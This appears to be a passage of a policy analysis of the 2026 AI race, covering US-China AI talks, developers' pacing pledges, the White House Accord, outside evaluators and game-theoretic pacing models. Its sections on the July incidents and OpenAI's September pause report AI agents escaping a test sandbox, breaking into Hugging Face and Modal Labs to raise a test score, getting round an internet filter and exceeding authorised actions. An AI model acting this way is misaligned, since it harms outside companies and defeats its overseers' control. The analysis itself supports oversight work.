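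However, one of them might be right, and the case for a national race rests largely on that possibility. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States should compete hard to stay ahead. He argued that a good lead would let it use some of its extra time for safety work at the most dangerous moment, and would allow it to negotiate an international safety regime. He also feared that authoritarians with superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. Rendall and colleagues consider this fear reasonable.

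Armstrong and colleagues' model gives the argument some support. With an enmity of 0.5, doubling the leader's advantage from 0.2 to 0.4 raises its safety from 0.4 to 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster from 60 to 20 percent. Stopping has its own dangers, because less careful developers might eventually build superintelligence if the careful ones stopped. Rendall and colleagues accept that states might refuse the monitoring an agreement would need, and that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run.

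But a lead makes the world safer only if the leader gives up some of it. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner assumed the American government would treat safety as an important goal, while the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. His plan also requires China not to attack while the United States builds superintelligence first, and then to accept American terms or lose its government. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also give a would-be dictator in the United States the same tools.

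Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's earlier argument about the risks of speed also applies to races between governments. A race leaves less time to solve alignment, takes money and people away from safety research, and encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for outsiders to check what developers are doing. With Rendall, they add that a race makes war more likely. AI capabilities are much harder to count than missiles, so each side could overestimate its strength. Either might also fear that the other would soon be able to find its submarines or shoot down its missiles. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods, but even a mistaken fear could make a government quicker to fire in a crisis. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is an obvious place for a crisis to begin.

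On balance, the argument for staying ahead is better than the argument for going faster. Chip controls can widen a lead without shortening anyone's safety tests, although they may make China more hostile. Pushing a country's own developers to hurry gains time, but this helps safety only if the time is later used for safety work, and nobody has yet shown that a government would use it that way.

### Deterrence by sabotage

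*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed a way to stop a race between states that don't trust each other. If one state made a bid for superintelligence that threatened the others, they would sabotage it. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on a training run and could, as a last resort, bomb data centres. The threat of sabotage would deter every state from making such a bid. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They thought that without some restraint of this kind, officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind a rival.

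In Tan's game, the threat of sabotage would work by taking away the prize. When *V* is 9, a state that races alone expects to gain 0.76. If a rival stopped the project before deployment, the state would lose its investment and get nothing in return. Racing alone would stop being worthwhile once the chance of successful sabotage rose above 43 percent, even without counting losses from any conflict that followed.

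Reaching that 43 percent would be difficult. Rendall and colleagues note that experts disagree about whether cyberattacks could disable a rival's programme. Bombing would be more reliable, but the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over research that looks harmless. Many officials still regard superintelligence as science fiction. If they became convinced that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself, they might take the risk, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The threat would then be most believable when carrying it out was most dangerous. Officials would also have to notice the AI's progress in time, and a training run is easier to hide than a missile base.

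### The September 2026 agreement

China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during a round of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which quotes the Chinese commerce ministry. Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington. On 25 September the White House announced that the two governments would hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and have a channel for reporting incidents to each other.

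The Chinese government confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical apart from the name of the dialogue. The White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, and Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House said the next exchange would happen "by November 2026", and Beijing said "in November".

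Trump and Xi sounded further apart than their statements were. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Trump had said before the summit that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", and that China agreed. Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

The White House did not say when the channel would start. It also did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July, and Australia later said that one had breached a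 government health portal.

Triolo added that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. A channel between the two governments is of little use if neither learns of an incident. The agreement could give the US government a reason to regulate its developers other than slowing them down, and China could hardly object to a rule it also had to adopt.

The channel could stop an accident from looking like an attack, which would help a great deal in a crisis. It does much less about the race, because a government learns little from knowing that a rival will report its accidents about whether that rival is preparing to deploy AGI.

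In a speech on 10 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to share their best methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing these methods would probably make a race less deadly, but states might be just as likely to race. In the earlier example with a prize of 5, suppose better testing raises the chance of safe deployment from 80 to 90 percent for both states. If both race, each expects to lose 0.25 instead of 2.5. But a state that races alone expects to gain 0.6 instead of losing 1.8, so the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Safety research is still well worth sharing because it removes most of the expected loss, but it can't replace an agreement on pace.

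### Shenzhen and after

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (Rediff, 2026) gives both governments' accounts. If Bessent's account is accurate, the agreement went further than Xi's November 2024 understanding with President Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons.

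But no written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry's summary mentioned keeping AI under human control but not limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. It is also unclear whether a person would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole, so the agreement was too vague for either side to show that the other had broken it.

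The United States and China kept competing throughout. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that week, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Bessent argued that American labs had to keep their lead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI, and the Commerce Department tightened its rules on Chinese companies renting advanced chips in overseas data centres (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Chinese orders for the H200 had fallen, which Bessent attributed to China's efforts to build its own chips. If those efforts succeed, Washington will have less influence over how fast China can develop AI.

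The two governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. They prepared for it through their trade negotiations, with Bessent leading for the United States and Vice Premier He Lifeng for China. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, had suggested that the two sides first define what counts as a serious risk, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen to a side that failed to report one.

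## Leaders call for a slower pace, July–December 2026

On 12 September 2026, the heads of four leading Western AI developers publicly backed a slower pace. None of the leading developers had agreed to the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023. Their tone changed because AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had attacked real companies during tests that summer. Thirteen days after the four leaders spoke, the American and Chinese governments announced their dialogue on AI.

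### The July incidents and the employees' letter

On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. According to Axios, the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Nobody had asked them to attack either company. Amodei later wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

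By the end of July, more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter urging the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. They wrote that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Fortune (2026) reports that they wanted a way to verify a slowdown and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

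These employees described a race that their rivals kept them from leaving, and they asked for the usual remedies, verification and a common rule. Their testimony is better evidence than a chief executive's because most of them didn't have to justify the company's strategy in public. But Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, so the letter wasn't entirely independent of management. A company can also endorse a request for joint restraint without slowing down in the meantime.

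Anthropic had already made a conditional pledge in June. Lawfare quotes the company as expecting to "slow down or temporarily pause" if its closest rivals verifiably did the same. There was no way to verify a slowdown or pause, so rivals could not have triggered the pledge.

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some work on their own that summer. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, then began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* on 31 August that it had halted cybersecurity tests involving outside systems and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Both companies were responding to security failures they urgently needed to fix, so these pauses are weak evidence of what either would do without an incident.

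### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for wanting a slower pace. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it had become better at helping to build the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

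He defined pacing as giving companies enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outsiders enough time to confirm that they have done so, rather than halting training. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

| Step | What it involves | Who has to take part |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside assessors with employee-like access check safety practices and report incidents | One company can do it alone |
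| Democratic coordination | Developers agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress | Developers in democracies, with government help |
| Global coordination | Democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments | Rival states |

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators immediately. Amodei called them the key to verifying any promise to slow down, but a developer could admit evaluators without slowing down.

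ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes the global agreements Amodei had in mind, from easiest to hardest. Governments might first ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. They might then require tests before release, and perhaps eventually set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He compared this limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with its deterrent.

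Amodei thought that without a global agreement, democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because Chinese projects that had not slowed would otherwise pull ahead. The limit therefore depends on the size of that lead, and estimates of it differ.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) lists the responses to the essay in order. Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after it appeared. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier", and at 7 p.m. Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed working out. Altman had also told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

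Altman went further than the other two by also promising that OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators. He said the company did not need to wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules before addressing safety. But no company said in these responses how much it would slow down or by when. In a stag hunt, rivals who publicly agree are more likely to trust each other, but an undated promise does little to build that trust because nobody can tell when a company has broken it.

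OpenAI soon paused again, and by 25 September it had stopped training and testing its most capable models to work on safety and security. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had got round a filter on its internet access five days earlier. A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

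OpenAI gave up a planned product during close competition, which a company would not do just for appearances. But a company that cared only about profit might also have withheld this model, since customers would not want software that exceeds its permissions.

### Trump's refusal and the White House Accord

Donald Trump had no interest in slowing down. Axios reported in mid-September that he thought the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". On 26 September he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. The developers could not expect him to provide the enforcement their employees had asked for.

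On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

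Each company agreed to four layers of control. It would monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure they did not break into other systems. An internal team would check that the monitoring worked, and an outside auditor or evaluator would check it independently. A committee of independent directors would receive both sets of reports and see that the company fixed any problems.

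Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common auditor or single testing method. The companies promised to meet and agree on standards. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes a passage in which the companies accept that governments might later turn the four layers into law.

The Accord therefore resembles the first of Amodei's steps, though an outside auditor may see much less than an evaluator working inside the company. None of the Accord's four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI, so a developer could comply fully and still race. This may explain why companies with very different views of the danger all signed it.

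### Six evaluators at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remained off limits.

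Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. The terms followed a dispute in which Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

The other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked. OpenAI followed in November with its pilot involving four organisations.

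Security specialists disagreed about how much six people could do. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs said that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" because they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Both can be right, because a small team can't certify that a company is safe but can check a few specific claims, such as whether a training run started when the company said it did.

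On 5 November, METR published an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Tech Trenches, a newsletter critical of Anthropic, gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times and adds that about 80 percent of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI.

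This matters for Anthropic's remaining promises to delay, which apply once a model has roughly doubled the rate of AI progress. If AI accounts for 80 percent of a doubling, it has raised the rate to about 1.8 times its earlier level, just under the threshold. METR's range is too wide to show whether Anthropic has reached the threshold, and its measure may differ from the policy's. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

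### New models and a stock-market listing

The developers kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Google released four Gemini 4 models, starting in mid-October and ending with Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement".

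These releases are weak evidence that the September endorsements were empty. Opus 5.5 must have been nearly finished when Amodei published his essay, and holding it back would not have undone the training. A slower pace would show up later, as longer gaps between generations. If those gaps don't lengthen in 2027, that will be much stronger evidence.

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. In its prospectus, filed on 26 October, it warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", as Tech Trenches reports. It also disclosed that it had recently decided to delay the early training of a new model by more than a month. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record. Most of the public did not hear about the training delay until the end of November.

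### Anthropic's announcement of 30 November

Amodei announced in the second part of his essay that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a huge amount of data. Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

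Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. They are also rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only 12 to 23 percent of the lead over China. So the delay exposes Anthropic mainly to competition from OpenAI and Google, which a national law would also slow down. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller experiments continued during the delay, so Anthropic lost somewhat less than six weeks of progress.

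Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* lists other changes. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and had fixed more than 18,000 security issues. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse.

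Anthropic also committed to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on safety, security and alignment is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. He compares the wait to the control rods that prevent a runaway reaction in a nuclear reactor.

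How much a wait slows development depends on how much each new model speeds up research. Researchers can still use the old model during the wait, so they lose only the extra speed of the new one.

| Research speed with the new model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as fast | 60 days | 65 days | 80 days | 90 days |
| 10 times as fast | 9 days | 22 days | 63 days | 90 days |

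If a new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, a 14-day wait delays a developer by less than five days. If it makes research ten times as fast, the same wait more than doubles the time between generations, but a new generation could still arrive about every three weeks. A 90-day wait would hold the interval at 90 days in both cases. The 90-day wait that Amodei asks Congress for would therefore slow development far more than the 14-day wait Anthropic has adopted. If only one developer waited 90 days, it would fall furthest behind when AI was speeding up research most.

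The statistician Olle Häggström thinks the voluntary wait is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that AI might need six more generations to reach a dangerous level once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days at most. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour. He now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison.

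Amodei proposed the longer wait as part of a law with five principles. Companies would have to assess risks before training a frontier model, using it internally or releasing it. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models and could block those with unacceptable risks. Every frontier developer would have embedded evaluators. The other two principles are the limit on recursive self-improvement and a rule for pacing the frontier in general.

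For the general rule, Amodei considered capping the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. He preferred to block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. An agency would set those levels. Under such a law, developers would no longer set the thresholds and judge their own models against them, as they do under the safety frameworks they write for themselves. States could set stricter rules, and a company that complied would still be liable for harm. But Tech Trenches points out that the essay names no bill or sponsor for the speed limit.

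### OpenAI's proposed limits

A few hours later, Altman and Brockman published their own proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that the aim of keeping people in control justified continuing to build AI, but was also "the reason to place limits" on how far superintelligence outstrips human abilities. They argued that competition gives people choice and prevents a concentration of power, and that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems.

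Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes their two principles. The first is that there should be limits on how much smarter than people AI becomes, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. These limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. The second is that developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

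OpenAI suggested measuring capability by combining other tests with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that always gives it a probability of one in five has a perplexity of 5. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ and has decided to publish its own progress, although the figures are commercially sensitive.

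The measure has weaknesses. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Jakub Pachocki, the OpenAI chief scientist who had suggested common measures on 22 November, admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between labs. Perplexity also misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, so a developer could use them to make a model much more useful without crossing a threshold. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures because the company calculates them with internal code.

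OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what a model does. Researchers can currently read the reasoning a model writes out while it solves a problem. In Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Brockman said this may work less well as models do more of their computation without writing it down. He also said that OpenAI had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive.

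Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and asked other developers to make the same commitment. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they cited the competitive disadvantage caused by the September pause as a reason for common standards. This is the complaint of a developer that cannot slow down alone without losing ground, though OpenAI had at least accepted some of that disadvantage before making it.

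But the proposal does not specify where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Rivals would have to trust a promise that each would interpret for itself. The proposal also gives governments no specific role. Altman had welcomed a federal framework in September, so he may have left that part to others.

### The deadlines of 3 December

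Members of the administration's AI task force met the Accord's signatories on 3 December to discuss how to carry it out. CNA reports the dates they set.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for monitoring the alignment of their models and preventing unexpected access to other systems |
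| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates make the Accord easier to check than it was in September, since a company either has an auditor by the end of December or doesn't. They are much less useful for judging quality, because each company chooses its own auditor and sets its own internal standards, and it hires the auditor a month before the standards are due. None of the deadlines concerns the speed of development.

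### Words and deeds

The table compares the autumn statements with the actions of the three developers whose records are clearest. Delays are much harder to confirm than releases, which anyone can see.

| Developer | What it said | What it delayed or shelved | What it released afterwards | Who can verify this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agreed to pace the frontier, then proposed shared limits | Training runs in August and September, and GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6 Astra in September, after the August pause | The public can see the release. OpenAI is the source for the pauses, and the press for the shelving |
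| Anthropic | Called for pacing, then for a law | Pretraining by at least six weeks, and some general releases | Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | The public can see the releases. The prospectus mentions the delay, and METR could check it if given the records |
| Google | Hassabis endorsed Amodei's direction | No known delay | Four Gemini 4 models | The public can see the releases. Only Google knows whether it slowed any training |

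OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted delays, while Google did less to act on its endorsement. OpenAI held back a model that had failed its tests, which it might have done anyway. Anthropic's delay reveals more about its priorities because it postponed training although nothing had gone wrong, but the only evidence available to outsiders is the company's own documents.

The prospectus makes Anthropic's claim of a delay more credible, because a false statement to investors can have legal consequences. Even Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably changed its schedule, but it objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original or can tell when the work is good enough to continue. The 14-day wait has the same problem, since the company decides which research counts as safety work. METR's team could settle some of this by publishing when pretraining began and what the new model did in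 its first two weeks.

### Were the developers trapped?

If OpenAI and Anthropic sincerely want to slow down but are trapped by competition, they should do so when they can see their rivals slowing down. The events of autumn 2026 were only a rough test of this. Anthropic decided on its delay before 26 October, and OpenAI had announced its broader pause a month earlier, so Anthropic may have felt safer waiting. But the passage announcing the delay does not mention OpenAI. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* reports that OpenAI complained of making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards. Without verification, neither company could have responded confidently to the other's restraint.

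Anthropic's measures are evidence of its sincerity because they set back its own work. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that the company was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, which will keep slowing its progress after the delay ends. On the other hand, Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Some funds had to buy the stock that day because an index provider was adding it, so the rise does not show that investors liked the delay. It does suggest that they did not expect a six-week delay to hurt the company much.

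Competition from China may also put less pressure on American developers than they say. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. They train on the output of American models, copy proven methods and benefit from leaks. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy. The article concludes that limits on computing power would probably shrink the American lead but not eliminate it, and that longer tests before public release might not shrink it at all.

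These estimates come from one analyst and concern moderate slowdowns. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than any American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, then negotiate. A delay as long as the one Lifland wants therefore almost certainly needs China's agreement, although a short one doesn't.

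### The charge of regulatory capture

On 12 September 2026 David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it so that they serve its own interests. Sacks had accused Anthropic of this in 2025.

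By that test, both companies did better than Sacks expected, since they slowed some of their work without a law. But this does not rule out capture, because a company can make a modest sacrifice now and still gain from the rules later. A company that has just raised $81 billion could more easily afford government tests, embedded evaluators and a long wait than one trying to catch up. Amodei's proposal would cover only developers at or near the frontier, which spares small companies but not the challengers closest to Anthropic. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, also objected that Amodei had given little thought to controlling the officials who could block a model.

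A leaked draft bill is better evidence of capture. In October Politico reported on the draft, which Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden some state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. After the leak, Anthropic said it would revise the part about state law.

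The November proposal is much stricter than the draft on both points. Anthropic may have changed its mind, or it may have asked for what it thought Congress would pass. If the draft is a case of regulatory capture, it differs from the kind Sacks described, in which heavy rules keep competitors out, because light federal rules that override stricter state ones would benefit every developer. UA.News cites the economist Alex Tabarrok, who replied to critics that real capture happens slowly and mostly out of sight, while people debate AI rules in public. The draft bill weakens his point, because the public learned of it only through a leak. The next bill Anthropic supports will show which version it is willing to use its political influence to pass.

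### Self-regulation by the wrong people

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects that the leader of a company winning the race should not decide how to slow it. In his view, Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. He notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. Altman, whom Karpf trusts less, did postpone OpenAI's listing and gave safety as the reason.

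Amodei had compared outside evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf's best argument against this is that the government requires banks to admit supervisors and can impose large fines. Evaluators whom a company invites in may also earn far less than the staff they assess, and may hope to work there themselves. Karpf thinks this would look more like the relationship between Enron, the energy company that committed fraud, and Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop it. He quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who argues that METR is too small and that Anthropic can revoke its authority at any time.

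Anthropic has partly addressed this. It says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company, and METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. METR published a report in November, but with redactions, so its freedom to publish has limits. Anthropic still chooses its evaluators and can end the arrangement.

When Karpf wrote in September, Amodei's only firm commitment was voluntary. By the end of November, Amodei was asking for a regulator that could block Anthropic's models, and he wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Karpf's criticism now applies better to the Accord, under which each company picks its own auditor and answers to its own board.

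## Could rival companies slow down without a law?

In April 2026, five months before the heads of the leading developers endorsed a slower pace, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts asked why a joint pause should be hard (*An easy coordination problem?*, Grace 2026). She pointed out that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all say AI is a huge danger, yet all appear unable to leave the race. If the four agreed to pause together, she doubted that they would fail to persuade the other people they needed or to find a way to check on each other. She also suggested that at least one of them could probably contact China's leader and offer him something he wants. The four are rich, powerful and clever, and one is a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about alliances, but she felt they were not putting their full ability into the problem.

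Grace's post, a list of questions, shifts the burden of proof to leaders who call a joint pause impossible. They ought to be able to say who was asked and who refused. The post doesn't prove that the problem is easy, but the events of September partly supported her view. All four men endorsed a slower pace within a day, though they didn't specify how much slower or when.

Her argument is weaker when it comes to people the four men don't control. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, who was not on her list, responded to the September call without endorsing it. He argued that developers already have a strong incentive to fix their models because nobody buys a dangerous product. Staff and investors would also have to go along with a long pause. In 2023, OpenAI's employees showed that nearly all of them could leave together if another company was ready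 to hire them.

Two economic models from the autumn of 2026 help show what the four would have to overcome. Competitors can hold each other back without a signed agreement in one model, but not in the other.

### When pacing pays for itself

Fudenberg and Koh finished their model twelve days after Amodei's first essay on pacing. In the model, two firms each choose a speed of development at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety, which includes both alignment research and society's readiness, advances at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen at any time while the more capable firm is ahead of safety, but not otherwise, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. Pacing means advancing at exactly the rate *g*.

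A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β. If both firms race, their profits grow at α − β. If both pace, their profits grow at *g*(α − β). Racing rather than pacing thus adds (1 − *g*)(α − β) to profit growth, but it also exposes the firms to a hazard λ, the rate at which disasters happen when capability is ahead of safety. A hazard of 0.1 means roughly a 10 percent chance of disaster in a year.

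Suppose *g* is 0.5, α is 0.3, β is 0.1 and the firms discount future profits at a rate *r* of 0.3 a year. These numbers are invented. They also assume that the hazard stays the same however far capability runs ahead, although the model allows it to rise. The value of each path, measured in years of current profit, is:

- Both pace: 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) = 1/(0.3 − 0.1) = 5
- Both race: 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ) = 1/(0.1 + λ)

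The two values are equal when λ = (1 − *g*)(α − β), which is 0.1 here. The discount rate affects both values but not this threshold. When λ is above the threshold, each firm would be better off if they both paced.

The same comparison determines whether pacing can last when each firm decides for itself. If joint racing is worth more, pacing can't last, because a firm that races gets at least the joint racing payoff whatever its rival does. The rival can't go faster than the racing firm, so it can't make the danger greater or the racing firm's profit lower than under joint racing. If joint pacing is worth more, pacing can last. The threshold of 0.1 is therefore also the lowest hazard at which pacing is an equilibrium.

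However, racing remains an equilibrium up to a higher hazard threshold, (1 − *g*)α, which is 0.15 in this example. Two firms that slow down together each lose some growth but suffer less from the other's progress, while a firm that slows down alone loses the growth without that benefit.

| Hazard | Value if both pace | Value if both race | What is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 6.7 | Only racing |
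| 0.12 | 5 | 4.5 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.20 | 5 | 3.3 | Only pacing |

The middle row, which covers 0.1 to 0.15, is a stag hunt, in which two firms would both gain from pacing but can get stuck racing. This range is (1 − *g*)β wide, so it grows the more a rival's progress hurts a firm's profits.

In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader does most of the slowing. A firm that is behind races until it catches up. The leader waits for it because it expects both firms to pace afterwards, and it loses if they don't. In one of their examples, a leader with a small lead paces until its rival catches up, finds that the rival is still racing, and starts racing again. The leader loses about 1.5 percent of its payoff by trying. This small loss supports using a short slowdown to test whether a rival is willing to pace, though the loss would differ with other numbers.

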